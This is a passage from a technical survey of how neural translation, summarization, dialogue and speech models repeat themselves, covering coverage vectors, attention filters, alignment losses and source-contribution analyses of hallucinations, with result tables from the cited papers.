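Here $\tilde{r}(w)$ is the remaining allowance, which starts at $\hat{r}(w)$ and falls by 1 every time the decoder writes the word. Suppose "germany" starts with an allowance of 1.2 and has $\hat{g} = 0.9$. The adjustment first multiplies the word's probability by 0.9. After one use, the allowance is 0.2 and the multiplier is 0.18. After a second use, the allowance is negative, so the multiplier is zero and the word can't appear again.

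This is a firmer guarantee than any coverage vector gives. A loop uses up the allowance of every word in it, so it has to end, much as a phrase-based translator has to stop when it runs out of unmarked source words. The phrase-based translator must mark every source word before it finishes, but the allowances don't all have to reach zero, so the network can overestimate them. The training objective encourages this by penalizing underestimates five times as heavily as overestimates.

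The researchers trained on about 3.8 million pairs from the Gigaword news collection. With the limit, ROUGE-1 rose from 34.27 to 36.30 on Gigaword and from 29.60 to 32.28 on DUC-2004, a smaller headline test. In one example, the ordinary network wrote "china germany germany germany germany and germany at world youth championship", and the network with the limit wrote "china faces germany at world youth championship". The researchers chose their examples to show repetition and did not report how often it occurred, so it is unclear how much the limit reduced it.

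The estimates were poor. The network's estimate rounded to zero for 44% of the words that occurred once in the human headline, and was zero or one for 71% of the 206 words that occurred twice. Such errors can suppress legitimate repetition, which is rare in headlines but common in longer texts, where names recur. The method would also need an estimate high enough to cover every "the" in a long document.

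### Changing the attention directly

Other summarizers of the period modified the attention or the information it retrieved. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) surveys several of these designs, including the temporal attention that Sankaran and colleagues had introduced for translation. Distraction subtracts a weighted sum of the information retrieved at all earlier decoding steps from the information retrieved at the current step. Intra-decoder attention lets the decoder attend to its own earlier states, so it has a record of the summary as well as the article.

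See and colleagues tried temporal attention and found it "too destructive" because it distorted the attention and made the summaries worse. They suggest that it is better to give the attention mechanism a record of where it has already attended, as the coverage vector does, than to change its output afterwards.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing repetition in convolutional abstractive summarization*, compared the methods within one network and proposed a method of their own. Their summarizer is convolutional, so it computes each position's vector from a window of neighbouring positions instead of carrying a state forward. In its attention maps, both copies of a repeated sentence attended to the same part of the article.

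Their attention filter blocks such returns directly:

1. It splits the article and the summary into segments at punctuation marks.
2. When the decoder finishes a segment of the summary, the filter adds up the attention that the segment's words gave to each token of the article. It then selects the most attended tokens, as many as the segment has words.
3. If more than three of the selected tokens lie in the same segment of the article, the filter marks that segment as used.
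4. From then on, it reduces the attention on every token in the marked segment to a minimum.

Segment size affects which details a summary can include. When the filter used whole sentences, the model mentioned the arrival of a celebrity couple's son but could no longer return to the same sentence for his name. When the filter used the text between punctuation marks as segments, the summary included his name.

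Liu and colleagues measured the share of each summary taken up by sequences of at least three words that recur in different sentences. Four judges also rated the readability of 300 summaries from each system on a five-point scale, with human summaries set at 5:

| Method | Repeated text (%) | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.86 | 2.95 |
| Temporal attention | 17.94 | 3.18 |
| Temporal and intra-decoder attention | 15.62 | 3.46 |
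| Coverage vector and coverage loss | 7.77 | 3.66 |
| Attention filter | 3.27 | 4.42 |
| Human summaries | 0.51 | 5.00 |

The temporal attention result agrees with See and colleagues' experience, but the filter result complicates their explanation, because the filter also overrides the attention and it worked better than coverage. How firmly a method blocks a return to source text already attended to may matter more than whether it informs the attention or overrides it.

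Coverage removed more than half of the repeated text here, but the remaining share was still 15 times the human level, whereas See and colleagues had come close to the human level. The network's design could explain the difference, since its convolutional decoder has eight layers, each with a separate attention distribution, and no copying mechanism to tie the output to any of them.

A record of source positions also fails when the article repeats itself. One article mentioned twice, in slightly different words, that the footballer Oriol Romeu was on loan to Stuttgart. The filter marked the first mention as used, the decoder moved on to the second, and the summary reported the loan twice. Coverage would have the same weakness, because it records which positions the decoder has attended to, not their content. To catch these cases, Liu and colleagues added a check during decoding that rejects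 a sentence too similar to an earlier one. Blocking repeated three-word sequences removed the repeated text completely, but the resulting summaries scored only 3.62 for readability.

### The objection that summaries lack a clear correspondence

Coverage methods for translation rely on a correspondence between source words and output words. Jiang and colleagues argue that this correspondence "rarely holds" in open-domain dialogue or abstractive summarization, in which a system writes its own sentences. But three years earlier, See and colleagues had used coverage to almost eliminate repetition in a summarizer, which seems to contradict this argument.

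The coverage loss requires only that a repeated sentence comes from repeated attention to the same place in the source. The attention maps of Liu and colleagues support this assumption for summaries. It is weaker than assuming that every source word has a counterpart in the output.

The pointer-generator also copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% in the human summaries. When a summary consists largely of copied passages, it corresponds to its source almost as closely as a translation does. The 2017 result therefore shows that coverage works for a summarizer that mostly extracts, but not how well it would work for one that rephrases as freely as a person does.

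The objection is strongest for dialogue. The chatbot that kept saying it had been out of town was answering a greeting that didn't mention being away, so the source had no matching position to mark as used.

Even so, Jiang and colleagues found that a memory of past attention reduced repetition in dialogue. They fed the result of the previous attention step into the recurrent decoder's next input, so that its state could track where it had attended. A gate that combined the two inputs lowered repetition further. Past attention can evidently help even when the output has no close counterpart in the source. The same gate did not reduce repetition in a transformer, and they suspect this is because a transformer has no state that carries information from one step to the next.

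Summarization moved to transformers soon afterwards. In *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue*, See (2021) reports that copying and coverage mechanisms, common in recurrent summarizers, were largely absent from transformer ones. Most transformer summarizers still used greedy decoding or beam search. On several data sets, human judges rated summaries from the largest version of one of these, PEGASUS, as highly as human-written ones.

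## Coverage in transformer models

The coverage vector that See and colleagues used in summarization is hard to build in a transformer because a transformer has dozens of attention distributions for each output word and computes all the words at once during training. Coverage brought almost no gain in translation. It has worked better in tasks where the output follows the source piece by piece, such as recognizing handwritten formulas or converting text to speech.

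### Which attention to add up

To find out which part of a transformer's attention could serve as an alignment, Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, tested how well each decoder layer matched human word alignments. They averaged the eight heads in a layer, linked each output word to the source word with the highest average weight, and calculated the alignment error rate in percent:

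| Language pair | Layer 1 (bottom) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 (top) | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 90.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Romanian-English | 92.9 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 48.4 | 38.6 |
| English-French | 80.7 | 81.7 | 73.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 37.9 | 23.2 |

The bottom three layers are almost useless as a record of what the decoder has translated. Garg and colleagues think that these layers mainly build a representation of the text written so far, and that the higher layers then use that representation to find the right source words. A coverage vector that summed attention from all six layers would mix one fairly good record with several nearly useless ones.

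Layer 5 aligns words better than the recurrent systems did. Tu and colleagues' best model had an alignment error rate of 50.5%, although on a different language pair. A transformer can therefore contain a usable alignment, but someone has to find the layer or head that holds it.

### Why a running record slows training

In training, a translation model receives the reference translation as input, so a transformer can process all output positions in parallel. A mask keeps each position from attending to later words.

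Coverage prevents a transformer from computing attention for all output words in parallel during training. The coverage vector for the tenth word is the sum of the attention weights for the first nine. If coverage also influenced those weights, the network has to compute them one word at a time. A recurrent network already works in this order, so adding coverage slowed Tu and colleagues' model only a little. A transformer loses one of its main advantages, but only in training, because both architectures generate text word by word.

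### Feeding past attention back into translation

Rosendahl, Herold and colleagues (2021) accepted this drawback in *Recurrent Attention for the Transformer* to see whether translation would improve. They noted that a transformer's attention formula has no direct link to earlier attention decisions, and they added such a link in three places.

One group of changes extends the query, the vector that the decoder compares with each source word. The researchers appended the result of the previous attention step, the previous weight on the source word, or the total weight on that word so far. The total weight is the closest of the three to the coverage vector, but it doesn't include fertility.

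Another change adds the result of the previous attention step to the list of source words that the decoder can attend to. On Romanian-English development data, two of the four versions tested scored 35.9 BLEU, against 35.7 for the unchanged transformer. A version that inserted the previous result without transforming it scored 33.8.

The remaining changes act on the attention scores themselves. One mixes each score with the previous step's scores in a window of 11 source positions, which encourages attention to stay in the same area. The other subtracts past attention directly:

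$$e'_{i,j} = e_{i,j} - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\alpha_{k,j}$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the usual score of source word $j$ for output word $i$, the sum is the attention that word $j$ has already received, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

The researchers trained six-layer models on 612,000 sentence pairs for Romanian-English, 208,000 for Turkish-English and 227,000 for English-Italian. The table gives BLEU on the test sets and the training time relative to the unchanged model:

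| Change | Romanian-English | Turkish-English | English-Italian | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 1.0× |
| Previous attention result in the query | 33.8 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 5.6× |
| Previous weight in the query | 34.3 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 6.0× |
| Total past weight in the query | 34.2 | 19.7 | 29.1 | 6.1× |
| Extra entry to attend to | 34.0 | 19.8 | 28.9 | 7.5× |
| Scores mixed with previous scores | 34.2 | 19.6 | 28.7 | 5.4× |
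| Past attention subtracted | 34.3 | 19.5 | 28.7 | 7.9× |

No modification improved BLEU by more than 0.2 points on any language pair, and every one made training at least five times slower. Training slowed partly because the computation ran word by word and partly because the extra links used more memory, which meant smaller batches. The translation edit rate, which measures the corrections needed to turn the output into the reference, also barely changed. Its largest change was a worsening from 70.2 to 71.2 for Turkish when past attention was subtracted.

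Rosendahl and colleagues conclude that self-attention already gives the decoder enough information about earlier steps. This is plausible because the decoder can attend to everything it has written, and its upper layers can use that information to choose the next source word. The plain sum of past attention had raised BLEU by 1.1 points in recurrent translation, so the transformer seems to have removed most of the problem that coverage solved there.

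The experiment provides much weaker evidence about loops, because the researchers did not measure how often the systems repeated themselves. Raunak and colleagues showed that a model can loop on most of a small group of inputs and still score normally on an ordinary test set. The edit rate counts every surplus word as an error, so a long loop affects it more than it affects BLEU, but it is still an average and can hide loops that occur on only a few inputs. A decoder also copies its own earlier text through self-attention, so a history that is good enough for choosing the next source word can still contribute to a loop.

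The subtraction was also small. The researchers chose $\lambda = 0.5$ after tuning. If their keys had 64 entries, as in the standard configuration they roughly followed, a source word that had received one full unit of attention lost 0.0625 from its score, reducing its weight by about 6% relative to an unused word. Ten units, as in a long loop, would reduce it by about 46%. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect from a stronger penalty, although the tuning gave no sign that one would improve translation quality.

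### Dialogue and hard tokens

Jiang and colleagues did measure repetition, in chatbots. They calculated the distinct n-gram ratio of each reply for single words up to 4-grams, averaged the four ratios, and sorted the replies into ten groups. Their score combines the group sizes and gives the most repetitive groups the most weight. Lower is better, but the score grows with the number of replies, so only figures for the same data set are comparable:

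| System | DailyDialog | Movie Dialogs | Ubuntu Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 8.04 | 36.71 | 208.7 |
| + past attention in the next input | 5.70 | 28.15 | 173.0 |
| + past attention and a gate | 5.50 | 29.00 | 157.1 |
| + past attention and token reweighting | 2.71 | 22.45 | 101.4 |
| Transformer | 7.72 | 42.50 | 79.84 |
| + token reweighting | 6.67 | 28.61 | 75.11 |
| + double weight for every token | 6.42 | 39.13 | 150.6 |
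| Human replies | 4.78 | 40.24 | 32.01 |

Feeding the previous attention result into the decoder's next input lowered the recurrent model's score by 17% to 29%, and the gate helped further on two of the three data sets. Jiang and colleagues considered the transformer's design already similar to this input feeding, so they added only the gate to it. This was unsuccessful, and they give no figures for it.

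They then looked for a cause that both architectures share, and proposed that models repeat themselves when some tokens remain hard to predict at the end of training. Their remedy changes the training loss for a token to which the model gives probability $p$:

$$-\big(\cos(\pi p) + 1\big)\log p$$

The reweighting factor is 1.95 for a hard token with $p = 0.1$ and 0.05 for an easy one with $p = 0.9$, so training concentrates on the hard tokens. Reweighting lowered the transformer's score by 14%, 33% and 6%, and the recurrent model's by 20% to 53% on top of input feeding. The method does not use the source.

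The evidence that hard tokens cause repetition is mixed. Doubling the loss of every token, which amounts to a higher learning rate, did slightly better than reweighting for the transformer on DailyDialog, though it was much worse on Ubuntu. The researchers kept the version of each model that repeated least on validation data, which may make all the results look better than they are. On Movie Dialogs, human replies scored 40.24, worse than every recurrent model, so a lower score there isn't necessarily an improvement.

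The unmodified transformer repeated itself about as much as the unmodified recurrent model on the two smaller data sets. Self-attention may give a translation model enough history, but it did not prevent repetition in dialogue, where the source constrains the output much less than in translation.

### Coverage in transformer summarizers

A simple way to handle multiple attention heads is to sum them. In a Stanford student project, *Transformers and Pointer-Generator Networks for Abstractive Summarization*, Deaton, Jacobs and Kenealy summed the decoder's heads into one distribution and used it both for copying words and for See and colleagues' coverage loss. Their transformer had only one layer, so they did not have to choose which layer's heads to sum.

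The coverage loss raised ROUGE-1 from 22.10 to 22.93, while blocking repeated two-word sequences during decoding raised it to 25.31. One summary with coverage still ended "in his home in kiev , in kiev". The students trained on 40,000 examples and stopped while the models were still improving. The version with coverage also trained for 95 more passes through the data, which may explain part of its small gain.

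Nair and Singh (2021), in *On Reducing Repetition in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the coverage loss to the output vocabulary instead of attention. They summed the probabilities the model had given each word at earlier steps, and the loss penalized overlap between these sums and the current probabilities. This works with any number of attention heads, but the sums no longer track which parts of the source have been covered.

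| Training method | Repeated 4-gram rate (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.2 | 21.25 |
| + coverage loss on output words | 22.1 | 21.75 |
| + temporal attention applied to output words | 24.3 | 20.36 |
| + penalty on similar word vectors | 22.1 | 20.81 |
| + unlikelihood training | 9.4 | 25.39 |

The coverage loss barely reduced repetition. A penalty that only pushes the vectors of different words apart lowered the rate by the same amount, though it doesn't address repetition directly. Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood training reduced repetition far more. The coverage record may handle common words badly. After a few sentences, the accumulated probability of "the" is well above 1, so the loss penalizes every further use in full, whether or not it is part of a loop. The summarizer was also weak, with a ROUGE-1 score ten points below See and colleagues' basic recurrent model,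 so the loss might affect a stronger one differently.

### Tracking source words without attention

Suzuki and Nagata's limits on how often each word may appear do not depend on attention either, so they would work in a transformer. Zhang, Kamigaito and colleagues (2021) object in *Generic Mechanism for Reducing Repetitions in Encoder-Decoder Models* that such methods assume the input is longer than the output, which is true of summarization but often not of translation or dialogue. The paper proposes checking whether the decoder's states together still account for the source sentence.

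At each output step $j$, an extra layer turns the decoder's final state into a probability distribution $q_j$ over the source vocabulary. The method adds up the corresponding word vectors and compares the total with the sum of the vectors of the actual source words:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i} E x_i, \qquad \tilde{q} = \sum_{j} E q_j, \qquad \text{reward} = \cos(\tilde{x}, \tilde{q})$$

The matrix $E$ contains the word vectors, and $x_i$ selects the vector of source word $i$. If the decoder's states kept pointing to one source word and not to the others, $\tilde{q}$ would point in a different direction from $\tilde{x}$ and the reward would fall. The extra layer is used only during training.

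On German-English translation, surplus repeated tokens fell from 1.244 to 1.229 per sentence. Almost all of the gain was in long sentences. The number fell from 6.37 to 6.04 for sources of more than 50 tokens and did not improve for short sentences. In a chatbot, repeated words fell from 0.755 to 0.699 per reply and repeated 4-grams from 0.056 to 0.045.

These effects are small, and the reward can miss repetition. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so an output that covered the entire source twice would double $\tilde{q}$ without changing the reward. Like the coverage loss, the method does not train the model to leave a loop.

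### Why the coverage penalty needs a trained head

The coverage penalty of Wu and colleagues seems easier to move to a transformer, because it only changes how beam search scores finished or partial translations. In practice, it can cause the repetition it might be expected to prevent. In *Applying length and coverage penalties*, a thread on the forum of the translation toolkit OpenNMT, a user reports that a large transformer began to repeat two- and three-token sequences at the end of its translations with the length and coverage penalties both set to 0.2. The user later confirmed that the coverage penalty was responsible. In another thread, *Question about beam search coverage penalty in opennmt-tf*, a user describes very long, repetitive translations that disappeared with the penalty turned off. These reports are anecdotes without error rates, but the penalty's formula explains them.

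If attention reflects which source words have been translated, the decoder can reduce the penalty by translating the neglected ones. Otherwise, it can raise the attention totals only by writing more words.

Suppose a ten-token source has been translated correctly in ten tokens, but the attention head that supplies the weights always puts 0.91 on the final full stop and 0.01 on each of the other nine source tokens. Each of those nine then has a total of 0.1, and with a strength of 0.2 the penalty is $0.2 \times 9 \times \log 0.1 = -4.14$. Ten more output tokens raise each total to 0.2 and shrink the penalty to $-2.90$, which raises the score by 1.25. If the extra tokens form a loop and each has a probability of 0.95, they lower the log probability by only 0.51, so beam search ranks the looping translation above the correct one.

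The remedy is to train one head to align. Garg and colleagues choose an arbitrary head in layer 5 and add this loss to the usual translation loss:

$$-\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{i,j}\log A_{i,j}$$

$A_{i,j}$ is the head's weight on source word $j$ for output word $i$. $G_{i,j}$ is the target weight, which is 1 if $i$ is linked only to $j$. If $i$ is linked to several source words, the target weight is split equally among them. For an output word with one link, a weight of 0.5 on the correct source word adds 0.69 to the sum, and a weight of 0.05 adds 3.0. The links can come from the averaged attention of an ordinary transformer or from a statistical alignment program. The other heads are not trained to match the links, and translation quality did not decline.

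OpenNMT likewise tells users that they need this kind of training to get usable alignments from a transformer, and its implementation constrains the first head of the last layer. The timing of the training can matter, as it did for recurrent models. *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports poor results when a transformer received alignment information from the start, so the model had to be trained without it first. The paper suggests that the model may have relied too heavily on the alignments and made too little use of its other heads.

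A trained head would fix the misleading totals, but the formula still wouldn't directly penalize repetition. Garg and colleagues also got their most accurate alignments by letting the head attend to the complete translation, which isn't available while beam search is still extending partial translations.

### A parallel form of coverage for handwritten formulas

Coverage has been more clearly successful in handwritten formula recognition, where a model converts an image of a formula into LaTeX. The model can read part of the image twice or miss part of it, much like over- and under-translation. Recurrent recognizers used coverage against both errors, and early transformer recognizers, which had no coverage, were less accurate.

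Zhao and Gao (2022), in *CoMER*, found a way to add coverage without giving up parallel training. Each layer first computes ordinary attention weights $A$ for all output steps at once, then a running total of them, and finally a correction to the original scores $E$:

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} A_k, \qquad \hat{E} = E - \phi(C), \qquad \hat{A} = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{E})$$

The function $\phi$ is a small learned network that also takes neighbouring parts of the image into account. The running total uses the uncorrected weights, so no step depends on the corrected weights of an earlier one, and a single cumulative-sum operation produces all the totals. The drawback is that the totals record where the layer would have attended without coverage, which may differ slightly from where it did attend.

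Adapting coverage to a transformer also required reducing memory use. The formula from recurrent models combines coverage with the other inputs inside a tanh function, so it needs a vector for each combination of output step, image position and head. With 100 steps, 1,000 positions, 8 heads and vectors of 256 numbers, that is about 205 million numbers per layer for one image. Moving the coverage term outside the function replaces each vector with a single number, for a total of 800,000.

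The record can come from the same layer, from the corrected weights of the layer below, or from both. Zhao and Gao compared all three with a transformer without coverage on 986 formulas from a 2014 competition and counted the formulas with no errors:

| Coverage record | Fully correct formulas (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.17 |
| Same layer | 57.51 |
| Layer below | 58.11 |
| Both | 59.33 |

They had used this test set to select their models, which could have inflated the gains. But the full system also gained 3.2 points on the 2016 test set and 3.4 on the 2019 set. For formulas longer than 50 symbols, it was up to five times as accurate as the transformer without coverage. They did not count repeated symbols, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from less repetition.

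Three differences may explain why past attention helped here but not in Rosendahl and colleagues' translators. Zhao and Gao trained on only 8,836 formulas, far fewer examples than any of the translation models had, so their decoder may have learned less about tracking the source on its own. Formulas also contain many identical symbols. After a decoder writes one $x$, its output alone doesn't identify which $x$ in the image it has read, but a record of positions does. Finally, $\phi$ is learned, while the translators' subtraction had a fixed strength. Zhao and Gao expected their method to extend to translation and summarization but did not test it there.

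The design is still in use. *DTRNet* (Li, Zhu and Huang, 2026) uses it in a recognizer for Chinese schoolchildren's handwriting to keep the decoder from attending to the same character twice. The paper's comparisons do not isolate the design's effect.

### Speech synthesis

Speech synthesis suits coverage best. The source is a text, the output is a long series of audio tokens, and a correct reading goes through the text once, in order. This monotonic alignment allows a much stricter rule than a coverage vector. Attention may stay on the same piece of text or move one step forward, so it can't skip or repeat anything. *VALL-E R* (2024) describes earlier systems with this rule and points out that their decoders can use only one text token at a time, and that the methods were designed for encoder-decoder models, not for the decoder-only models that had become popular.

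*Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) compares several kinds of attention in the same system. With plain cross-attention, some of the output was unintelligible. Location-sensitive attention, which resembles the coverage vector because it feeds earlier attention weights into the attention score, did better but still often repeated words and was slow to train. Strictly monotonic attention had the lowest word error rate.

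Other researchers strengthen the alignment that a transformer learns by itself. *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) found that some cross-attention heads follow the text without special training, but that errors were especially common when the same token occurred several times in the text. The paper added a training loss that rewards heads for moving through the text in order, which made the system more reliable without new parameters. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reduced repeated and omitted speech in the CosyVoice2 model by guiding its attention.

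In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues (2026) scored all 336 heads of a decoder-only speech model with 530 million parameters by how closely their attention followed the text from left to right. Only three passed the threshold. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of its own recordings, one better and one worse, and added an alignment loss for these three heads on the better recordings only.

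An automatic detector flagged skipped, repeated or invented words in 29.8% of the original model's recordings, 15.0% after training on the pairs alone, and 11.3% with the alignment loss. About half of the flags are false, so the true rates are lower, but human listeners found the same order, with errors in 24, 10 and 5 of 53 recordings. Applying the loss to all the training data instead made the alignment much sharper, with the three heads concentrating almost entirely on single text positions, but the error rate was 28.6%, about the same as the original model's.

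The most direct descendant of the old translation record appears in Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*. Their method leaves the model unchanged and monitors one of its alignment heads while it speaks. It divides the text into equal sections and counts how many steps the head has spent on each:

1. If the head moves past a section that has received far fewer steps than the earlier ones, the method reports a skip.
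2. If the head stays in place for much longer than a section normally takes, the method reports runaway speech.
3. In either case, it returns to the point where the error began, changes the random seed, and forces the attention to follow the text until the model has passed the trouble spot.
4. Once the last section has received its share of attention, it ends the recording.

The final rule restores the stopping condition of phrase-based translation, which ended when no source words remained.

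The researchers generated ten readings of each prompt and recorded the worst word error rate. On prompts of more than 1,500 words, a Qwen3 speech model with 0.6 billion parameters had a worst-case rate of 35.2%. An older method that forces the alignment at every step lowered it to 11.5%, and the new method lowered it to 3.4%. On short prompts, the new method left the rate at 5.4%, but the older one raised it to 6.0% because it interfered with readings that had been correct.

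The results for another model, VoxCPM2, were much weaker. On prompts of more than 1,300 words, 70% of its readings contained a long skip or a long run of wrong words, and the method only lowered that to 57%. Constant forcing lowered it to 34%, but its worst-case word error rate was no lower than the unmodified model's. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to the model being unable to stay coherent over such lengths, since the errors usually came back after a restart.

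## What a translation model reads from the source while it repeats

Stronger source grounding can stop a loop only if the looping model is making little use of the source, and coverage can help only if the model keeps returning to the same part of it. To find out which happens, researchers have measured how much each source token contributes to each output token. Most of this work concerns hallucinations in general, meaning translations unrelated to their source, whether they repeat phrases (oscillatory hallucinations) or are fluent text about something else.

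### Splitting a prediction between source and prefix

Attention weights don't show how much a translation model relies on the source, because they sum to one even when the source hardly matters. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) instead uses layerwise relevance propagation, which divides each prediction among the source tokens and the prefix (the translation so far).

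It starts with the score of the network's top choice, counts that score as one unit of relevance, and works backwards through the layers. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons that fed into it. Leaving out a constant term, neuron $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the value of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and -2, the method passes 0.45 to the first input, 0.15 to the second and nothing to the third.

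The total stays the same from layer to layer. In the decoder, some relevance crosses into the encoder through cross-attention and ends up on source tokens, while the rest ends up on the prefix. At every step $t$, therefore,

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Voita and colleagues applied the method to English-French transformers and averaged the results over 1,000 test sentences. The source contribution fell as the translation grew longer, with a sharp drop at the end-of-sentence marker. A low value late in a translation therefore doesn't by itself indicate an error. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

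The researchers then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence in the target language. The source contribution dropped at all positions, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long. Ordinary training may encourage this, because it never exposes the decoder to its own mistakes. Minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model generates, produced the highest source contribution after an unrelated prefix. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised it.

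### Three hypotheses

These results support a low-contribution hypothesis, which is that a model hallucinates because it relies too much on the prefix and too little on the source.

Under the older few-tokens hypothesis, a hallucinating model depends on a small set of source tokens throughout the translation. The hypothesis goes back to *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), in which Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues provoked hallucinations in recurrent models by altering the input and found telltale patterns in the attention matrix.

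Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) added a static hypothesis in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, under which the distribution of contributions over the source stays the same from one output token to the next. The hypothesis does not cover how large the total contribution is or how many source tokens share it.

Suppose a model translates three source words into three output words. The table shows how the source's contribution might divide among the three source words at each step:

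| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Static | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

The static row uses every source word, and the source as a whole could still account for most of each prediction. The model is reading the source, but what it reads gives no information about which word comes next.

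Each hypothesis could explain a loop. A model that ignores the source predicts from its own prefix alone, where earlier copies of a phrase make another copy more likely. A model that keeps reading the same few source tokens, or the same mixture of all of them, gets the same input from the source at every step and may well produce the same words again.

### Good and bad translations of the same sentence

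Hallucinations are rare, and a difference between a bad translation and a good one might simply reflect a difference between their source sentences. Xu and colleagues avoided both problems by producing a good and a bad translation of nearly the same source. They took 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English-Chinese transformer and altered the English in one of three ways: deleting characters at random, capitalizing random words, or inserting a random token at the beginning. They kept a pair of translations if it passed three tests:

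1. The translation of the original sentence had a BLEU score above 30 against the human reference.
2. The translation of the altered sentence had a BLEU score below 3 against the translation of the original.
3. The translation of the altered sentence was not mostly a copy of the English.

This left 2,200 pairs, 1,307 of them from inserted tokens. One source sentence says that the group Republicans Abroad is not running a similar election. The model translated it well, but after the researchers removed a few letters, as in "Repulicans" and "runing", it wrote that administrators may keep or delete comments under their jurisdiction.

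The researchers counted a hallucination as repetitive if it had at least three more repeated n-grams than its source. They compared only 30-token sources and cut every output to 15 tokens, so the measurements cover only the beginning of a loop.

Inserted tokens are especially disruptive when the model has memorized the sentence. Raunak and colleagues trained ten German-English models on different subsets of the data and measured memorization by how much better a sentence's translation was when the sentence had been in the training set. When they put common words in front of the sources, 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences led to at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 randomly chosen sentences. Xu and colleagues also took their sentences from the training data, so their pairs may include many memorized ones.

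### The total contribution stayed high, but the distribution stopped moving

The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the good translations, contrary to the low-contribution hypothesis. The difference was about 0.1, on a scale where the source and prefix contributions add up to 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier result differed because a model's own output is unlike a prefix inserted by researchers. However, their average combines repetitive and fluent hallucinations, so it doesn't show how much the source contributes during loops alone.

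They also tested whether hallucinating models depend on the uninformative end-of-sequence token of the source. This token made up 10.8% of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in good translations.

To test the few-tokens hypothesis, they averaged each source token's contribution over the whole output and calculated the share of tokens above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, all three tokens in the example's moving row count, but only two of the three in the static row do. The share was lower in hallucinations. The contribution was concentrated at the beginning of the source, even when the misspellings were spread throughout the sentence.

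For the static hypothesis, they divided the output into segments of $k$ tokens and averaged the source contributions within each segment, which gives a vector $\bar{R}_m$ for segment $m$. With $M$ segments, staticity is the average cosine similarity between neighbouring segments:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \cos\!\big(\bar{R}_m, \bar{R}_{m+1}\big)$$

With one-token segments, the static row has a staticity of 1 and the moving row 0.26. For each output, Xu and colleagues used the highest staticity among segment lengths of one, two and three tokens.

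The next table compares hallucinations with their good counterparts. Each number is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation, so that 1 means a difference of one standard deviation:

| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Staticity, from relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity, from attention weights | +1.92 | -1.10 |
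| Share of high-contribution tokens, from relevance propagation | -1.05 | -1.13 |
| Share of high-contribution tokens, from attention weights | -1.03 | +0.51 |

Staticity separates the two groups much better than the share of high-contribution tokens does, and it is highest in repetitive output. Attention weights agree with relevance propagation for repetitive hallucinations but give the opposite result for fluent ones. A coverage vector is made of attention weights, so it would miss the static pattern in fluent hallucinations.

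Staticity can also be high when the source distribution moves in a cycle. If a model alternates between contributions of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, neighbouring tokens have a similarity of only 0.26, but all two-token segments have the same average, so the staticity is 1. The score therefore does not distinguish a short loop that alternates between two source words from one that reads a fixed mixture. Coverage should discourage both, since both return to the same source positions. A repeated phrase longer than three tokens might not raise the score at all.

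### Natural errors and conflicting measurements

Xu and colleagues next checked whether the patterns also occur in errors that nobody provoked. They trained a very small classifier on the artificial pairs, with staticity and the contributions of the first and last source tokens as inputs. They tested it on 423 German-English and 408 English-Chinese translations that bilingual annotators had labelled, including 189 and 111 hallucinations, respectively. The table compares its F1 scores with those of simpler detectors:

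| Detector | German-English F1 | English-Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Without source token contributions | 74.4 | 85.3 |
| Without staticity | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| Counting repeated n-grams only | 53.7 | 66.9 |

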